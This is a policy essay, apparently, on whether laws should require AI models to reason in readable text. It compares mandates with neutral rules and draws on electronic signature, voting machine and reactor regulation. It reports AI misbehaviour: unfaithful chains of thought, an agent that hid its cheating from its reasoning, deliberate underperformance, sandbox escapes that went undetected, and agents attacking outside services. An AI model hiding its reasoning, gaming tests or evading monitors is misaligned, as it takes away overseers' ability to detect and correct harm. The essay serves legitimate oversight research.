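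In OpenAI's 2025 tests, monitors did better when they could read chains of thought, which suggests that a demanding standard would have favoured models that reason in text at that time. But the tests didn't establish that every possible monitor of a latent-reasoning model would fail, and later models may give a different result. Whether an outcome rule effectively requires reasoning in text can therefore change with each generation of models and monitors.

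Its automatic expiry is only as good as the test. If the test is too easy, the mandate expires before a real substitute exists, and nobody has to take responsibility for ending it. A neutral rule would be sufficient on its own if it met these conditions:

1. The tests capture most of what readable reasoning tells overseers, including signs of misbehaviour that nobody anticipated.
2. Someone independent of the developer applies the tests early enough that changing the architecture is still affordable.
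3. The tests can detect faster growth in unwritten reasoning, or the standard leaves enough margin to survive it.
4. The rule covers internal use and all serious competitors, with penalties larger than the expected gain from switching.

Lawmakers could do a lot to make the tests independent and extend the rule's reach, although covering foreign competitors might require an international agreement. The other two conditions depend on measurements that researchers can't yet make reliably. Until they can, a neutral outcome rule would probably work best against architectures whose effects appear in early prototypes, and worst against gradual changes that look harmless in each new model.

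## Would a rule that names an architecture protect the wrong safeguard?

A law that capped opaque serial depth would avoid most of the measurement problems of an outcome rule, but low depth does not ensure that a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Critics of architecture rules think such a cap would lock in a safeguard that already misleads people and may soon stop working.

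### Text that misleads

For *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answer into test questions and picked out the cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. A faithful chain of thought, meaning one that reflects what actually drove the answer, would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought did so only about a quarter of the time, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

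DeepSeek's R1 reached 39%, according to the explainer's Japanese edition, 科学なるほど新聞's *AIの「考え中」の文* (2026). For Claude, the chains of thought that left out the hint were about 1.4 times as long as the ones that mentioned it, so a reader couldn't have spotted them by looking for suspiciously short reasoning. The chains that left it out often went through the options one at a time, as if that was how the model had reached its answer.

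A depth cap would not have prevented this. Still, the experiment is weak evidence about long hidden plans, because copying an answer from a hint takes almost no reasoning. A model can do it within a single forward pass, and no architecture forces the model to write that step out.

Training can also teach a model to hide what it is doing. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised an AI agent during training for writing about cheating in its chain of thought. According to Naru News, the agent cheated less but didn't stop, and it no longer mentioned cheating in its reasoning. A rule that names an architecture would not have prevented this, or the accidental grading of chains of thought that OpenAI later found in its own training runs.

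Reasoning can become hard to read even when nobody penalises it. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, spends much of his time reading frontier models' chains of thought. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) reports his finding that words such as "craft", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" became far more common as training went on. Schoen estimates that these words keep roughly their English meaning about a third of the time and are otherwise too vague to pin down. In one chain of thought, the phrase "disclaimer illusions" appeared in the middle of a mathematics problem, and then the mathematics continued. He says this happens because nothing in training pushes the chain of thought towards standard English.

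AISI's December results also suggest that controllability is rising. Recent models could omit specified content from their reasoning more reliably than earlier ones, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often models omit content in ordinary use, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

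The reasoning text is still useful for monitoring. Baker and colleagues also tested two monitors on a trick in which an agent quits a set of tests early so that it appears to have passed. A monitor that saw only the agent's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one that also read its reasoning caught 95%. Reasoning can therefore help a monitor even without the full admission that the hint experiment looked for.

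A model's written reasoning may be least reliable when overseers need it most. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong, as it is when a model deliberately underperforms.

### Training models to write more informatively

Some of the damage may be repairable. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, point out that ordinary training shapes a chain of thought to produce good answers, while a monitor uses it to predict what the model will do. They added a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's output.

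For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The researchers calculate how probable the model finds an output after its own chain of thought, and compare this with the average probability of the same output after every chain of thought in the group:

reward = (1 / length of output) × log [ P(output after its own CoT) / average P(output after each CoT in the group) ]

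In a group of four, suppose a one-token output has a 90% chance after its own chain of thought and a 10% chance after each of the other three. The average is 30%, so the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If all four chains of thought are interchangeable filler, the output is equally likely after each, and the reward is zero.

The training focuses on the least informative chains of thought, so the model gains little from making clear ones clearer. It also penalises the model when the same chain of thought starts to lead to different outputs, which discourages it from inventing a private code. The training doesn't use a monitor, so there is no particular one for the model to learn to evade.

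Anwar and colleagues tried this on three test models with degraded reasoning:

| Test model | What degraded its reasoning | Before the extra training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, writing code | Training to pass visible tests while evading a monitor | Cheats 86% of the time; the monitor catches 1% of cheats | Cheats 27% of the time; the monitor catches 37% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, customer support | Documents that taught it to conceal product defects and described a monitor | Denies 56% of defects; the monitor catches 40% of denials | Denies 25%; the monitor catches 93% |
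| GPT-OSS-120B, science questions | Training to keep its reasoning short | Monitorability score has fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 | Regains 56% of the loss and keeps 80% of the saving in length |

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of cases in which the model misbehaved and the monitor missed it. This share fell from about 85% to 17% for the coding model and from about 34% to under 2% for the customer support model.

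The coding monitor still can't be relied on, since it misses more than 60% of the remaining cheats. On competition mathematics, the model with shortened reasoning regained only 24% of what it had lost. Rewarding longer reasoning alone did about as well for that model but did not work for the others. After that training, the coding model's monitor caught just 4% of cheats.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) reports gains from three other training methods. The gains varied between models and monitors, and the paper's two measures of monitorability sometimes led to different conclusions about the same task.

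Nobody yet knows how well such gains hold up in the strongest models. Anwar and colleagues want to see whether the gains survive further training and deliberate attempts at evasion, particularly as models get better at working without written reasoning. In OpenAI's September tests, instructions could make GPT-6 Astra less monitorable but could not make it more monitorable, so telling a model to be open is apparently not enough.

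If the method works at scale, that gives some support to an architecture rule. This kind of training can only improve text that a model writes and uses, so it can do much less for a developer that has moved to latent reasoning. But the rule would still cover only part of the problem, because in all three test models training caused the damage and then repaired much of it without any change to the architecture.

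### Will the safeguard last?

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, accepts that protecting the chain of thought has been worth the effort. But in September 2026 he called the chain of thought "so fragile as to be an unacceptable backstop for long-term AI safety". He saw no sense in making human-readable chains of thought a matter of principle, and thought coordinating everyone around such a brittle technique was about as bad a strategy as he could imagine.

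An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon made a related argument that readable reasoning is at best a by-product of current training methods, and that people need to preserve monitorability itself.

Recent measurements support Achiam's doubts about durability. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI now estimates Astra's time horizon without written reasoning at about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best model AISI had tested before. draganover notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

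Christopher Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford, made a more technical case in July 2026. He had just attended a workshop on CoT monitoring where some participants wanted to ban recurrent architectures so that models would have to put all their reasoning into text. Potts thinks a ban can't achieve this, because even an ordinary transformer does a great deal of computation in every forward pass. A model might work out something harmful before it writes anything, or while it writes text that doesn't reveal the harmful reasoning. He concluded that reliable monitoring requires studying internal states, and that researchers should build better tools for doing so instead of seeking a ban.

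Potts concedes that this is an unsurprising conclusion for an interpretability researcher, and he has little confidence that the existing tools will be enough. He also named a result that would count against CoT monitoring. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face the day after the workshop, and Potts bet that the agents' chains of thought would contain a detailed record of what they had done. He wrote that if they didn't, the field should radically rethink the whole project. The investigators later relied heavily on those chains of thought, so he seems to have won his bet. This is good evidence that readable reasoning helps people reconstruct an attack, but not that reading it would have stopped this one.

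Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation disagreed with Achiam, arguing that if something is useful now and has no long-term replacement, its eventual failure is not a good reason to break it early. Achiam answered that the technique was an unsound basis for safety even before it broke. Shavit replied that a whole literature, much of it from OpenAI, is about measuring how far people can rely on it.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, did not side with Achiam and Potts, though he might have had professional reasons to. He called the chain of thought the best current tool for safety and said that losing it would be "a major tragedy". He feared a gradual slide towards a large number of loops, but was not very worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4.

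Achiam and Shavit disagree less than they seem to. Achiam is mostly talking about what the industry should base its long-term plans on, and Shavit about whether to give up a working tool this year, so it is possible to agree with both. But an architecture rule with no end date would address Shavit's worry in the way Achiam likes least.

### What could take its place?

roon predicted that within a year, monitors based on interpretability would match or beat CoT monitors. Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher who had raised the alarm about Astra, did not expect strong, working interpretability of that kind so soon. He thought that methods based on internal states might well overtake CoT monitors in that time, but only because the chain of thought had lost nearly all its value.

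The simplest such method is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers at one point and predicts something about the model's behaviour. Anwar and colleagues provide a rare direct comparison between a probe and language models that read the model's text. They let a model with 7 billion parameters write part of its reasoning about a possibly harmful request. A probe and two language models then predicted whether the final answer would be safe. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe answers, so guessing would score 50%. Of the two language models, it includes only the better one.

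| Set of requests | Text monitor | Probe | Text monitor after monitorability training | Probe after monitorability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 71.4% | 74.6% | 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 74.1% | 73.4% | 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 68.5% | 69.8% | 73.6% |

The probe outperformed the text monitors every time, which is a better result for interpretability than many defenders of the chain of thought might expect. But the task suited the probe, because probes learn from labelled examples of what they have to predict, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. As Anwar and colleagues say, much of the appeal of a chain of thought is that it can reveal problems nobody anticipated. Their text monitors were also fairly small models, and a stronger one might have closed the gap.

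The model in this experiment was also reasoning in text, so the results are weak evidence of how well a probe would work on a model that reasons in vectors for thousands of steps. Training the model to write more informatively also improved the probe's accuracy by 3 to 9 points. At least in this small model, readable reasoning and interpretability worked better together, so a developer that gave up readable reasoning might also weaken interpretability.

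In September, OpenAI was still investigating activation monitoring. Tomek Korbak wrote at the time that chain-of-thought monitoring had no good substitute. Greenblatt worried that a substitute would probably make people depend on AI systems to decode the internal states of other AI systems. A judge or legislator can read a chain of thought and form an opinion about it, which is much harder to do with the output of a probe.

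Overseers could also fall back on watching what models do, but that is getting harder too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests in which models tried to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the most weakly defended sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

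The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI was also testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Even so, the trend weakens the case for giving up readable reasoning on the grounds that overseers can watch actions instead.

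### How a mandate could backfire

Oscar Delaney co-wrote the 2025 report on policy options for preserving readable reasoning and published his own doubts alongside it. The report focused on new architectures as the greatest danger. While the team was finishing it, other researchers released examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 model that were very hard to decipher, although nobody had reported that o3 used neuralese. Delaney wondered whether the report had been too optimistic. He still thought readable reasoning was worth trying to preserve, but less clearly so than when the project began.

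His worry about a rush into latent reasoning after a failed agreement also applies to a failed mandate. Suppose latent reasoning is ten times as efficient, as in the median answer to his survey, and a mandate holds it back for three years. Without the mandate, developers might have made that gain gradually, roughly doubling their efficiency each year. If the mandate collapses, they can apply the whole tenfold gain at once to the computing power they have built up in the meantime. Overseers would then face an unusually large jump in ability just as they lost their main way of monitoring it.

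The jump would be more sudden if developers were ready for it. They would need time to make a new design work at full scale, especially if the law had kept them from practising on large models, but a mandate that covered only the largest models would let them solve many of the problems on small ones. The scenario also depends on a large efficiency gain. If the true gain is closer to what the feedback design achieved at 1 billion parameters, developers would have little reason to rush.

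Another danger is that once a law requires readable reasoning, companies and regulators may come to treat compliance as evidence that a model is safe, and put less effort into finding a replacement. Korbak and his co-authors recommended CoT monitoring only alongside other methods, and a statute could easily omit that qualification. But heavy reliance can develop without a mandate, as OpenAI had already chosen to rely mainly on CoT monitoring. A mandate might also encourage work on interpretability, because a company that wanted permission to use latent reasoning would have a strong reason to show that overseers could monitor its models without readable text.

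The rule would also not cover developers abroad. Delaney recognises that governments may worry about research moving overseas and says that an international agreement might then be necessary. He thinks an agreement would be difficult but not impossible if the United States and China both saw CoT monitoring as important. Until then, foreign developers could exploit any efficiency gains that the rule denied to domestic ones, and a larger advantage would make the rule harder to sustain.

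Openly published weights raise a different problem, because developers can't control what other people do with them. A user can run a looped model with more loops than its developer intended, and someone with enough computing power might convert an ordinary transformer to the feedback design. A rule that applied to developers at the time of release wouldn't cover either of these people.

This matters less for catching misbehaviour than it might seem. Readable reasoning protects people mainly when somebody reads it, and a criminal who runs an open model on private hardware is unlikely to install a monitor. The rule would help most at companies that already monitor their own agents, which are also the easiest developers for a government to find. An open model that reasoned in vectors would still be a loss for outside researchers, who use open models to study how reasoning goes wrong.

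### Keeping a mandate too long, or dropping the safeguard too early

Lawmakers don't know how long readable reasoning will stay useful, but they can compare the cost of misjudging it in each direction.

If a mandate stays in place too long, it hurts developers first, because their models are weaker or more expensive to run, and they pass some of the expense on to customers through higher prices. The objection is most serious if the rule blocks a design that is safer as well as more efficient, because the public would then lose out on safety too. That case is still hypothetical, since Achiam, Potts and roon all hope for better ways of reading models rather than for a particular architecture that would be safer than today's.

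If lawmakers give up the safeguard too early, much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. Winter lists several incidents from 2026 that hurt outsiders. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and the software service RubyGems, Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies. These incidents happened while developers could still read much of their models' reasoning. If they had been unable to read it, they would have found such behaviour harder to notice and to explain afterwards.

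A mandate would be easier to reverse than a move away from readable reasoning. A legislature can repeal a mandate, though that may take years, and the harm in the meantime is mostly delay, which developers can partly make up. To return to readable reasoning, developers would have to train new models and give up efficiency that their customers had come to expect. They would also still know that models without readable reasoning work at scale. If a serious incident happened before the return, no one could undo the damage.

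Some made-up numbers show how much this difference could matter. Suppose keeping a useless mandate until the next review does 2 units of harm, and dropping readable reasoning while it still works does 30 units of net harm. If p is the chance that it still works, keeping the mandate is better in expectation when 30p > 2(1 − p), that is, when p is above about 6%. But if latent reasoning is so efficient that keeping a useless mandate does 20 units of harm, p has to be above 40%.

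So the case for keeping a mandate through a period of doubt is strong if the monitorability tax is small, but may be weak if it is large. Delaney's scenario adds a drawback to keeping the mandate that grows with time. If a legislature holds on until the rule collapses under competitive pressure, the result could be years of less efficient models, followed by a sudden switch to models that nobody is ready to oversee.

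## How did earlier laws treat safety properties that only some designs have?

Lawmakers and regulators have tried both specifying a design and requiring a property. Utah wrote one cryptographic design into its law on electronic signatures and repealed the law 11 years later, when hardly anyone had used it. American guidelines for voting machines require a property that few designs other than paper have, but they don't require paper. American nuclear regulators wrote their safety criteria for one type of reactor, began discussing less design-specific criteria in the 1980s, and finished a general rule in 2026.

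### Electronic signatures

A typed name at the end of an email proves very little, since anyone could have typed it. A digital signature, a specific cryptographic method, is much stronger evidence. Biddle (1996) writes in *Misplaced Priorities* that such a signature can establish who sent a document, that nobody has altered it since, and that the sender can't credibly deny sending it.

The signer has two linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anyone can look up. The signer's software reduces the document to a short code, called a digest, and encrypts the digest with the private key. The recipient's software decrypts the digest with the public key, calculates a new digest from the received document, and compares the two. If they match, the document is almost certainly unchanged.

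The match doesn't show who owns the keys, because a forger could publish a public key under someone else's name. The method therefore needs organisations called certification authorities, which check people's identities and issue certificates linking each person to a key.

Utah's Digital Signature Act, signed in March 1995, put this arrangement into law. It set up licensing for certification authorities, gave legal force to signatures made this way, and divided the liability if something went wrong. According to FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and "Digital Signature" Legislation*, the act at first endorsed a particular certificate format by name. By 1996, more than ten other states were working on digital signature laws.

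Almost nobody used the method to sign contracts. In *The Emperor's New Clothes*, Winn (2001) described the online contracts that relied on such certificates as "trivially small in number, if not actually zero".

Liability was probably one reason. Biddle warned that consumers who took part faced potentially unlimited losses, while the act in effect capped a certification authority's liability. Credit cards protected consumers much better. Udell (2002), in *Utah's PKI experiment*, observed that online commerce depended on a $50 cap on cardholders' liability and treated fraud as a cost of doing business.

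Businesses also had other ways to identify people. According to Winn, online shops checked buyers with systems built for mail and telephone orders, and companies that traded regularly agreed in advance on how to identify each other. Supporters of digital signature laws had expected strangers to make contracts entirely online by trusting each other's certificates, but there was little demand for that.

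Utah had picked a good technology but legislated for a use that the market didn't want. The same cryptography did very well at securing connections between browsers and websites, where users didn't have to do anything. Winn cites a trade report that VeriSign had supplied financial institutions with more than 25,000 certificates for servers but only about 345 for their clients.

Winn also gives an exception. Under a system that federal energy regulators set up in 1996, companies use digital certificates to identify themselves when they reserve capacity on power lines. A mandate could work there because the regulator controlled a closed system with known members. Leading AI developers are also few and easy to identify, so in this respect they are more like the power companies than the public that Utah hoped to reach.

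Congress took the opposite approach in 2000 with the E-SIGN Act (*Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, 2023). Its general rule is that courts can't refuse to recognise a signature solely because it is electronic. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for the states, also named no technology. Freedman (2001) complained in *The Electronic Signatures Act* that E-SIGN aimed at neutrality but contained inconsistent standards.

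Utah repealed its act in March 2006. The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* says this was because Utah was out of step with the neutral laws of 2000 and because the technology had not become widely used in the state. The lack of use probably mattered more, because when Winn found almost no contracts, E-SIGN was less than a year old and Utah's act was nearly six.

The Utah Legislature's *Amendments to Digital Signature Act* (2000) had also reduced the state's role by changing "shall" to "may", so that a state agency no longer had to act as a certification authority. In *Erasing the Digital Signature Law*, Windley (2005), Utah's former chief information officer, didn't object to the repeal of an unused law, but thought the state should issue a digital signature with every driving licence.

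The neutral laws made electronic signatures valid without securing any of the three things on Biddle's list. A typed name can count as a signature. Winn explains that under the model state law, anyone who wants to enforce an electronic contract has to prove that the other person signed it, which is hard without a reliable way to link people to what they do online. Winn still preferred this approach, because the risk of losing in court gives businesses a reason to build secure systems.

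That reasoning works when the people who accept a weak signature bear most of the loss, but much less well for AI, where much of the harm falls on outsiders.

The same difference weakens the case for a compromise proposed at the time. Biddle (1997) argued in *Legislating Market Winners* that states should abandon digital signature laws because the laws imposed one view of electronic commerce. Melling replied in *Washington's Electronic Authentication Act* that legislatures could avoid picking winners by writing default rules that the parties could contract out of. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer and its customers could agree to do without readable reasoning, but the people at risk from a rogue agent would have no say in the contract.

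Utah's experience is decent evidence against promoting a safeguard before anyone wants to use it, but weaker evidence against protecting one that developers already rely on. The act encouraged a design rather than banning its competitors, so we can't learn from it what would happen if a law blocked a cheaper way to build AI.

### Voting machines

Some touch-screen voting machines store votes only in memory. If the software records votes wrongly, a recount adds up the same wrong records. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, proposed a test that such machines would fail. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected fault in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the result of an election.

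The software in a software-independent voting system is allowed to go wrong, provided that people can tell. *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) suggests imagining an attacker who can secretly replace any of the software. If the attacker could rig the election without fear of detection, the system is not software-independent.

Rivest describes two families of design that pass. In the paper family, voters fill in a ballot by hand and a scanner counts it, or a machine prints their choices for them to check. Officials can then count a sample of the paper by hand. In the cryptographic family, voters may get a coded receipt, which lets them check that the system recorded their vote correctly but doesn't reveal whom they voted for. Anyone can check the total.

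An expert committee recommended software independence for the US voluntary voting system guidelines in 2007. NIST's *Report of the Auditability Working Group* quotes the definition from that year's draft. In 2021, the Election Assistance Commission adopted version 2.0 of the guidelines, which requires software independence but not paper. Since few designs besides paper have this property, the requirement is close to a paper mandate in effect. Many states require paper outright.

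The two kinds of rule currently favour much the same machines, but they would treat a good cryptographic system differently. Such a system could qualify under the current guidelines, but a state that requires paper would have to change its law to allow it. However, an official can easily see whether a machine produces paper but would need considerable expertise to judge a cryptographic system.

The guidelines did little to spread the use of paper. Rivest notes that most American voters had used scanned paper ballots since the 2006 elections, well before version 2.0. Still, experts were able to state the purpose of a paper record precisely enough to put it in a technical standard without mentioning paper.

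This is the closest parallel to readable reasoning, because both safeguards let people check a system without understanding everything inside it. Rivest's slogan is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". The paper also explains that running practice votes through a machine on election day isn't enough, because malicious software might behave well if it received a signal that it was in a test. Researchers have the same worry about AI models that recognise when someone is testing them.

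Rivest also distinguishes what a design makes possible from what people do with it. A system with paper ballots is software-independent even if nobody audits the ballots, because an audit would be possible. Similarly, an architecture can force long reasoning into text, but someone still has to read it. One missing record can also make the others harder to check. If the register of who voted exists only in software, auditors can't confirm that the number of paper ballots is right. Likewise, a company's agents might each reason in text but send each other vectors that nobody can read.

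A voter marks a paper ballot by hand before any software is involved, but a model writes its own chain of thought. A chain of thought is therefore more like a ballot printed by a machine. Rivest accepts such machines on the assumption that enough voters will check the printout, which they can do because they know whom they chose. People checking a chain of thought have no comparable knowledge of what the model was actually working out.

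Elections also give checkers many chances to catch tampering, because an attacker usually has to alter many votes. Suppose a machine alters 200 printed ballots and each affected voter independently has a 5% chance of noticing. The probability that nobody notices is 0.95²⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 28,000, so weak checks can protect an election. But an AI might need to succeed only once, and a monitor with a 5% chance of catching a single catastrophic action would miss it 95% of the time.

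Officials can also use paper records to correct a wrong election result. Rivest calls a voting system strongly software-independent if they can do this without holding the election again. Reading a chain of thought after an attack can help investigators understand the attack, but it can't undo the effects.

Rivest considered it reasonable to ban software-dependent systems, which lack an independent check. If regulators did consider certifying one, he wanted much stricter requirements, including a formal proof that the software was correct and public disclosure of the source code.

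### Nuclear reactors

The American reactor fleet consists of light-water reactors, which use ordinary water at high temperature and pressure as a coolant. If a large pipe breaks, the building around the reactor has to withstand the pressure and hold in radioactive material. The safety criteria of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore call for an "essentially leak-tight barrier".

Other reactors may not need a leak-tight building. Some gas-cooled designs keep most radioactive material inside tiny coated fuel particles, and engineers suggested as early as 1965 that the buildings for these reactors could release pressure instead of containing it. The goal of limiting the release of radioactive material applies to every design, but the leak-tight building is a safeguard suited to one.

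Developers of other reactor designs struggled with criteria that assumed a water-cooled reactor. Idaho National Laboratory's *Guidance for Developing Principal Design Criteria for Advanced (Non-Light Water) Reactors* (2014) reports that the industry had consistently raised this concern. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes a past reliance on costly exemptions. According to slides from the NRC, the criteria were strictly binding only on light-water reactors. Other applicants therefore didn't always need an exemption, but they didn't know what the regulator would accept instead.

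The NRC has tried to solve this since the 1980s, according to its *Functional Containment Performance Criteria Background*. In 1986 the agency said its use of less prescriptive criteria would depend on the design and on "the ability to verify compliance". In 1993 the commissioners approved the idea of judging containment by how well it performed. In 2003 their staff asked them to accept buildings that couldn't hold pressure, as long as the plant met performance requirements. The commissioners declined because they didn't have enough information, and told the staff to develop the requirements first. Work on a broader rule stalled in 2007 and officially ended in 2016.

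By 2018 the staff had written separate versions of the containment criterion:

| Type of reactor | What the criterion asks for |
|---|---|
| Light-water reactors, and the general version for other designs | An essentially leak-tight barrier |
| Sodium-cooled fast reactors | A low-leakage structure that holds pressure, with leakage low enough to meet the radiation limits |
| Modular high-temperature gas-cooled reactors | A "functional containment" made of several barriers, inside or outside the reactor and its cooling system |

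The NRC's *Functional Containment Performance Criteria for Non-Light-Water-Reactors* (2018) proposed a method for all designs other than light-water reactors. The designer lists what could go wrong and sorts the events by how often they are likely to happen. More frequent events must have milder consequences outside the plant. The designer then works out which barriers keep each event within its limit and sets requirements for those barriers. The building counts as part of the containment only if the plant needs it to hold in radioactive material. An advisory committee supported the method but warned that setting requirements for individual parts of a plant would not be easy.

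In 2019, Congress required the NRC to write a "technology-inclusive" rule by the end of 2027. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that the agency finished more than a year early. The rule, known as Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Developers can still use the older rules instead.

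Part 53 first specifies what a safeguard must do. Under eCFR's *§ 53.230 Safety functions* (2026), the primary safety function is limiting the release of radioactive materials. The rule also requires identifying the supporting functions each plant needs, such as removing heat or controlling chemical reactions, and showing how the plant's design and staff will perform them. For the accidents that a plant must be able to withstand, Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes a radiation dose limit of 25 rem that applies to every design.

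The rule is less definite about rarer or more complicated events. The text reproduced by CustomsMobile (2026) requires risk objectives that are "acceptable to" the NRC and sets no number for them. This lets the regulator adapt to new designs, but it also lets a future regulator accept more risk without changing the rule.

In July 2026, the NRC proposed changing the rules again under an executive order. The package, set out in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let applicants under the older rules depart from the design criteria without an exemption, and would make conforming changes to Part 53. Part 53 is too new to show whether a functional rule makes reactors safer or leads to more of them being built.

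For AI, readable reasoning corresponds to the leak-tight building, and an overseer's ability to detect dangerous plans corresponds to limiting the release. But monitorability has no common unit of measurement like the rem. Engineers can estimate a radiation dose for very different reactors and compare each estimate with the same limit, whereas a monitor's catch rate depends heavily on which tests the evaluators choose. The NRC's 1986 condition that compliance be verifiable is therefore still largely unmet for AI.

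The commissioners' 2003 decision is a useful precedent for supporters of an architecture rule. When they couldn't tell whether a substitute would work, they kept the safeguard they understood and asked for better criteria. It is hard to say how much this caution held back other designs. The last American commercial reactor with a different type of containment got its licence in 1973, 30 years before the decision, so the decision can't explain most of the gap since then.

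### What decided whether the rules worked

In all three cases, people could describe the property without naming a design. The cases differed mainly in how people checked it. An expert can judge software independence by studying how a voting system works, before anyone uses it in an election. Engineers can calculate a reactor's expected radiation doses before construction.

Utah's law checked that people had followed a procedure, which is less reliable than checking for the property itself. Winn points out that a private key on a personal computer is no safer than the password that unlocks it. If the owner tapes the password to the monitor, a signature can be technically perfect and still not show who signed. A limit on opaque serial depth has a similar weakness, since low depth doesn't ensure that a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

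The test under an approach like Rivest's would be whether a design allows any independent check. This is easier to determine for a model that reasons entirely in vectors than for a looped model that still writes out most of its longer reasoning.

Rules that name a design also lasted longer when designs changed slowly. Criteria written for water-cooled reactors suited American reactors for decades. Paper ballots have changed so little that guidelines adopted in 2021 could reuse a definition from 2006. Utah passed its law in 1995, when nobody knew how online commerce would work, and within about five years online shops had settled on credit cards and encrypted connections. AI architectures are now changing at least as fast as online commerce did in those years.

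But technological change doesn't defeat every architecture rule in the same way. The reactor criteria hindered new designs by accident, because they were written with water-cooled reactors in mind, whereas a law against latent reasoning would hinder them on purpose. New designs would increase what is lost by keeping that law, but they would make it obsolete only if they came with another way to oversee the model.

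All three rules could be updated, so that alone can't explain why their results differed. Utah's legislature amended its act several times before repealing it, and the mistake did little harm because people were free to ignore the law. A new kind of voting machine can qualify under the voting guidelines without a revision if it meets the definition. The NRC could always have rewritten its criteria, yet it needed four decades and an act of Congress to finish a general alternative.

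Regulatory delay favoured the established safeguard in nuclear power because reactor developers needed a licence before they could operate. AI laws in the EU and the United States generally let developers switch architectures without prior approval, so delay under those laws favours the new design.

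## Which rules lie between neutrality and a mandate?

A law can single out an architecture without forbidding it. Such a law might require developers to publish how deep their models are, or bar them from using a very deep model until they show they can still monitor it. Companies could also commit to these measures voluntarily. The most detailed proposals so far concern disclosure.

### Publishing the depth

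On 10 September 2026, a week after Astra's release, Redwood Research asked AI companies to publish how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, how well they can monitor the resulting models, and what policy they follow when performance and monitorability conflict.

The report on architecture would give the opaque serial depth of the company's near-frontier models, which is the longest run of computation that doesn't pass through readable text. Redwood counts a general-purpose model as near-frontier if it is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes research prototypes that a company may never release, so outsiders could hear about a deeper design while it was still fairly easy to abandon. They heard about Astra's design from a leak two days before its release.

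Redwood suggests stating a model's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated the same way, so that anyone could check what the unit meant. Pachocki said Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but outsiders can't check that unit because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth.

Companies would also share their evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own experiments. Redwood sketches stress tests in which a model has an ordinary job and a secret harmful one, and a monitor tries to catch it doing the harmful one. Testers would first ask the model to avoid detection, then look for prompts that make it better at this, and then train it to do the secret job covertly. Reviewers would also study real misbehaviour that occurred when the company used its own models, and look for the largest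 steps of reasoning that never appeared in the text.

In the policy document, each company would explain which architectures it considers dangerous for monitoring, what test results would show that one was acceptable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood also wants to know roughly what share of research computing power and staff a company devotes to such architectures. This share could be the best early warning on the list, and it is probably what companies would least like to disclose.

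*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, recommends giving third parties access to chains of thought and publishing four indicators. Two describe the text. Naturalness is roughly whether it reads like ordinary language, and faithfulness is roughly whether it reflects what drove the answer. The other two, detection and uplift, describe how well monitoring works. In the OpenAI experiment, a monitor caught 60% of cheats from actions alone and 95% when it also read the reasoning, so detection would be 95% and uplift presumably 35 percentage points.

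The paper's audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that no company reported all four indicators, but each indicator was reported by at least one company, so a large developer can feasibly report any of them. OpenAI has also made its own tests easier to repeat by releasing most of its test datasets and the code for its score (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). One drawback is that later models may encounter the published tests in training.

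A disclosure rule lets the developer decide whether to use a model. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* describes some advantages of this approach. Companies have less reason to game a test that doesn't decide whether they can use a model. Researchers can also include tests that are too delicate to be pass-or-fail requirements, such as whether auditors notice a flaw that another team has planted. But a company could publish terrible results and still use the model.

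### Promises and audits

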